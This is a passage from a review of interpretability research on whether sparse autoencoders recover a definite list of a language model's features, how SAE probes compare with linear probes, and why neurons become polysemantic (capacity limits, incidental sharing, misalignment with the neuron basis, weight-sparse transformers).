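Elhage and colleagues' 2022 safety argument depends on being able to go through all of a network's features. This assumes that the network has a definite list of features and that some method can find it. Sharkey and his co-authors directly test both assumptions together by checking whether different SAEs agree.

Paulo and Belrose applied it in 2025 by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the learned features that were most alike, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of its partner. In SAEs with about 32,000 learned features, trained on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent were shared. In SAEs with 131,000, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were. The proportion of features with a counterpart rose slowly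 as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the learned features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One had a clear explanation (abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases) that predicted its behaviour well. So a single SAE is probably missing many features that a person could understand. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones, and longer training increased agreement, but larger SAEs agreed less. If there were one list of features and larger SAEs got closer to it, we would expect them to agree more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its features shouldn't be taken as a list of what the model truly uses.

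In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a definite list in another way. Adding some of a large SAE's learned features to a smaller SAE improved the smaller one's performance, which shows that it had been incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the directions another SAE had learned and found that these often broke down into combinations of simpler ones, so a large SAE may list compounds as if they were basic units. They recommend either looking for a different method or choosing whatever SAE size suits the task.

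*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) gives a less discouraging explanation of the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 learned features. On average, a learned feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Many appeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

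Individual unstable features did not reappear, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if several people had drawn different axes on the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data by packing known features into a region with few dimensions. The SAEs found the region but not the individual features. Because that data did have a definite list of features, disagreement between SAEs does not prove that a real network lacks one, but an SAE may be unable to find the list even if it exists.

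*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in its artificial data. The near-perfect recovery of 2022 evidently depended on the kind of data Sharkey and his co-authors had generated.

A learned feature may also make sense to a person without being one the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar to those for trained models. Bricken and colleagues had run a comparable control in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights, and they did see a difference. The shuffled model gave mostly features for single words and features they could make little sense of. But they judged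 this by inspecting the features, and the later result suggests that automatic scores can miss such a difference. Changing a feature and observing the effect, as with the apostrophes, gives better evidence that the network uses it.

### Are the learned features useful anyway?

SAEs could be valuable without giving a definite list of features if they help researchers do something simpler methods can't. The standard comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space separates, say, harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe can also take an SAE's learned features as input. If those features are the concepts the model works with, a probe that relies on a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

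In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple alternatives did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier. The team tested only probing and did not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

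Google DeepMind's team reached a similar result on a task relevant to safety. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests that use tricks to get around the model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on new datasets and unfamiliar tricks. Fitting even the training examples took about twenty SAE features rather than one, and probes using those twenty did distinctly worse on the new data. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes given only the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

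Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model lacked a basic concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to find it. They now doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists. Based on their own results and other negative findings, they made SAE research a lower priority, a year after scaling SAEs had been one of the team's main goals. They also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAE research. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Using SAEs, they had found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited.

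Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion the DeepMind team drew from the probes. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable features might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses many. A member of the DeepMind team replied that narrowly losing to linear probes would have been acceptable, but that such a wide gap suggests the SAEs lack the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right about probes limited to a few concepts, but it doesn't explain why probes also did worse on the full reconstruction, which had no such limit.

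The two sides disagreed less about what SAEs are. One participant compared them to clustering algorithms, which group data in helpful ways without revealing its true categories. Marks agreed, and accepted that anyone hoping for a complete and accurate list of features should be disappointed. Marks had never thought interpretability needed such a list, and thought it was mostly valuable for correcting a model when nobody has the data to isolate the problem. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on a more complicated one. But Marks still argued that, in principle, interpretability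 could solve this kind of problem and almost no other technique could.

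## From 2022 to 2026: testing and revising the capacity explanation

Sparse autoencoders work around polysemantic neurons but don't explain why networks have them. According to Scherlis and colleagues, features share neurons because dimensions are scarce. If so, sharing should increase as features become rarer, the most important features should each get their own dimension, and changing the architecture should change the amount of sharing. There should be little sharing in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

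These predictions come from a model in which all features are independent and equally rare. In real data, rare features usually also matter less to the loss, so it is hard to separate the effects of rarity and importance.

### Toy networks with neurons to spare

Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the capacity paper, soon tested what happens when neurons are plentiful. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) thank Scherlis, Sachan and Shlegeris for discussions of polysemanticity. Their data had 512 features, of which a typical input contained eight. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the original values. The network had a single layer of neurons, which the researchers could make as wide as they liked. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per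 cent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates (which set the size of weight adjustments), but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. So polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network has too few neurons.

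The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one keeps the neuron inactive until its input is fairly strong, which filters out interference. Jermyn and colleagues used this by starting every bias near −1 and letting it drift slowly towards zero. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate.

The intervention's effect on loss depended on the number of neurons. Loss was unchanged with 16 to 128 neurons, slightly higher with 256 to 512, and lower when there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, which agrees with the capacity explanation. But extra neurons need extra computation. When the researchers tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better for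 the same amount of computation.

Two of their findings fit the explanation less neatly. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to nearly every feature, about as many neurons as there were numbers in the input (65 for 64 numbers, and 33 for 32). Together these neurons raised every output slightly, in proportion to the strength of the feature. They were polysemantic because their function involved all the features.

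Sparsity also had mostly the opposite effect to the one the capacity paper found. As features became more common, more neurons became polysemantic, and when a typical input contained about 128 features, almost no neurons were monosemantic. This is probably because the random projection had already put the features in superposition before they reached the network. Sixty-four numbers are enough to recover eight features almost exactly, but allow only a rough estimate of 128. In the capacity paper's model, the features arrive intact and the layer of neurons is the only bottleneck. A later layer of a real network may have both inputs in superposition and too few neurons, so greater sparsity need not always mean more polysemantic neurons.

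### Both kinds of neuron in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers that detect a feature from at most k neurons. If a probe succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to identify the feature in the test data.

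For compound words such as "social security", the researchers found many neurons that responded to the pair but not to either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. In one layer, three of these neurons each responded to "social security" among many other things, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

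Other neurons seemed to represent a single feature of the whole context, such as whether the text is in French. One responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the corresponding increase was only 0.2 per cent.

The capacity explanation predicts roughly this division, since any particular phrase is rare, whereas the language of a text affects the prediction of almost every word. But Gurnee and colleagues also note that only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so two such phrases are never present together and can share neurons with little risk of confusion. Context features don't necessarily exclude each other. The capacity paper's formulas are for independent features, so they leave this difference out,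 and Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how much each feature mattered to the loss. Their result therefore supports the capacity explanation but doesn't show that importance, rather than mutual exclusion, determines which features share neurons.

On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, as one might expect if having more neurons lets more features have their own. But the pattern varied. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into more specific features, and the representation of compound words and parts of speech changed surprisingly little.

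It is also hard to establish that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, yet these titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest were section titles. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows that measures of polysemanticity can also wrongly classify a neuron as polysemantic when the inputs that activate it share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

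### Sharing by accident

Jermyn's networks had shown that polysemantic neurons can occur even when a network has more neurons than it needs. A year later, in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues worked out one way this can happen. Their network resembles Anthropic's toy model, but has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the size of its activations, like the one in a sparse autoencoder.

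Before training, each feature has a small random connection to every neuron. Training strengthens these connections in proportion to their size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. Large connections therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature is connected to only one neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

Two features may start out most strongly connected to the same neuron. If their connections to it have the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, as it does for the opposite pairs in Anthropic's model. Without interference to separate the features, the neuron ends up representing both.

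The expected number of such neurons comes from counting pairs of features. In a network with n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs. Each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing the same strongest neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs, which gives about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 of them in a network with 256 neurons and still 4 in one with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the counts matched the formula fairly closely.

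They call this a second origin of polysemanticity that doesn't exclude the first. A network with too few neurons has to share them among features to reach a low loss, but one with plenty may still share some because of how training began. A large network could contain neurons of both kinds. The two kinds would need different remedies. Adding neurons until there is one per feature would remove the need to share, but accidental sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. Changing the training procedure might prevent accidental sharing without changing the architecture. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a polysemantic neuron, adding a little noise to each copy and training further, in the hope that each copy will take over one of the features.

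A forum reader questioned the experiment's assumption that every training input contains exactly one feature, which meant that two features on the same neuron never caused an error. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. Lecomte agreed that the assumption was important but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of half a dimension, and on these inputs, giving it a full dimension would not reduce the loss. If the two features appeared together even rarely, separating them would reduce the loss, though perhaps by too little to undo the arrangement during training.

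The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary networks. In a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. It is still unknown how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

### Other routes without superposition

In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024), Lawrence Chan describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has no more features than dimensions. The feature directions may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, the possibility Scherlis and colleagues had set aside. The network may represent features non-linearly, so that they don't correspond to directions. Or it may memorise its data as something like a binary code, with no meaningful features.

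Chan thought misalignment one of the likeliest alternatives to superposition. He had trained small networks on tasks that had a perfect monosemantic solution, such as computing absolute values, and even those wide enough to reach zero loss tended to find polysemantic solutions. Misalignment can also be part of a sensible calculation. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

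Chan trained a four-neuron network that did approximately this. Its neurons respond to both x and y, so they look polysemantic if x and y are treated as the features. But the sum and difference of x and y could equally be called the features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic.

Chan had no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe. But his argument implies that polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence that capacity is scarce. That evidence has to come from the feature directions.

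### Overlapping directions in large models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, provide evidence of this more direct kind. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models get larger. They used a version of Anthropic's toy model in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. When the rule instead pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features with overlapping directions, and its loss was lower.

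In the networks with strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, m, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because when many vectors share a space, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the interference.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and its vector in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

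These results support the idea that limited dimensions make features share dimensions and that sharing lowers the loss. They fit less well with the sharp boundaries in the capacity paper's phase diagram. In the toy networks with strong superposition, common features overlapped less than rare ones, but the networks represented far more features well than they had dimensions, so those features could not all have had their own dimension. If 50,000 tokens shared 1,000 dimensions evenly, each would have a capacity of only 0.02. The weight decay experiments also show that the training procedure affects how much features share, even with the same data and number of dimensions, so training does not always find the best allocation of capacity.

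The study is a limited test of the capacity explanation. If a model represents all 50,000 tokens of its vocabulary in a few thousand dimensions, their representations have to overlap, and tokens are only the most obvious features of a language model. Liu and colleagues also studied the output matrix rather than neurons, and they did not calculate marginal returns, which a co-author of the capacity paper had proposed doing in 2022.

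Their advice conflicts with the aims of interpretability research. Because superposition helps language models, they propose encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones.

A low capacity also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost much information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a ReLU can recover two sufficiently rare features almost perfectly from one dimension, while no linear reading can. Capacity reflects only the linear reading, so the harm from a given amount of sharing depends on what the next layer can compute. Their survey lists seven quantities that researchers have called capacity.

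### Networks with very few connections

If architecture affects how much features share neurons, it should be possible to train a language model whose features share less. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting most of a model's weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which discouraged spreading a concept over many neurons.

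The models learned to predict Python code. For each of twenty simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail, then counted the connections that were left. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark needed only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the model copies this information to the end of the string.

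For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to interpret, but made the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and predictions. This is consistent with scarce dimensions being the problem, but the larger models also had fewer connections per neuron, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

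Jermyn and colleagues had tried to make wide layers practical to compute by removing connections at random, but this failed. Gao and colleagues let training determine which connections to keep and obtained readable circuits, but their models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

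Some polysemantic neurons remained, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the layers may still have been too narrow, since they had thousands of neurons, while a sparse autoencoder may have millions of learned features. Alternatively, a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, much as Sachan had suspected in 2022. The trade-off they found supports the view that sharing is useful to a network, and shows that changing the architecture can greatly reduce it, but with considerable drawbacks.

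Later work on these models examines individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Approaches that leave scarcity out

It may be possible to interpret polysemantic neurons without knowing why they are polysemantic. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They recorded how strongly neurons in several language models responded to texts from different categories, such as sports and business news. Each neuron's activations for a category formed a bell-shaped distribution, and in the neurons that responded most strongly, the distributions for different categories often overlapped little. The researchers therefore assigned each category a range of activation centred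 on its average, instead of the whole neuron.

To test this, they tried to remove one category from a model by suppressing neurons only when their activation fell within the category's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to performance on other categories than switching the neurons off completely. In Llama, the largest model they tested, the advantage was up to 14 points.

The method bypasses the capacity explanation, but only works where the ranges are distinct. They overlapped heavily in early layers and in neurons that responded weakly, and overlapped completely in some polysemantic neurons. Each text also had only one label. If a neuron represents several features that can appear together, their contributions add up, so a middling activation could come from one feature or from two weaker ones. The study's definition of polysemanticity is also broad, since it includes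 any neuron among the 30 per cent most active for two categories. A neuron that responds to both positive and negative film reviews would qualify, though it might represent only film reviews.

The capacity explanation's central idea is still widely used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes polysemantic neurons as a possibly efficient response to "dimension pressure" and rare features as natural candidates for sharing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, instead attribute polysemanticity to a change of basis. A network that represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" with one neuron each could represent them with three mixtures of those neurons without changing its behavior.

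Solinsky and Pakhomov make the same misalignment argument as Chan, but they offer it as background to a study of grammar and don't test it with an experiment. The argument holds exactly only for a network without activation functions. They acknowledge that activation functions encourage features to align with neurons, though not enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons. A change of basis also can't make room for more features than dimensions, yet they use sparse autoencoders to look for 32 times as many features as dimensions.
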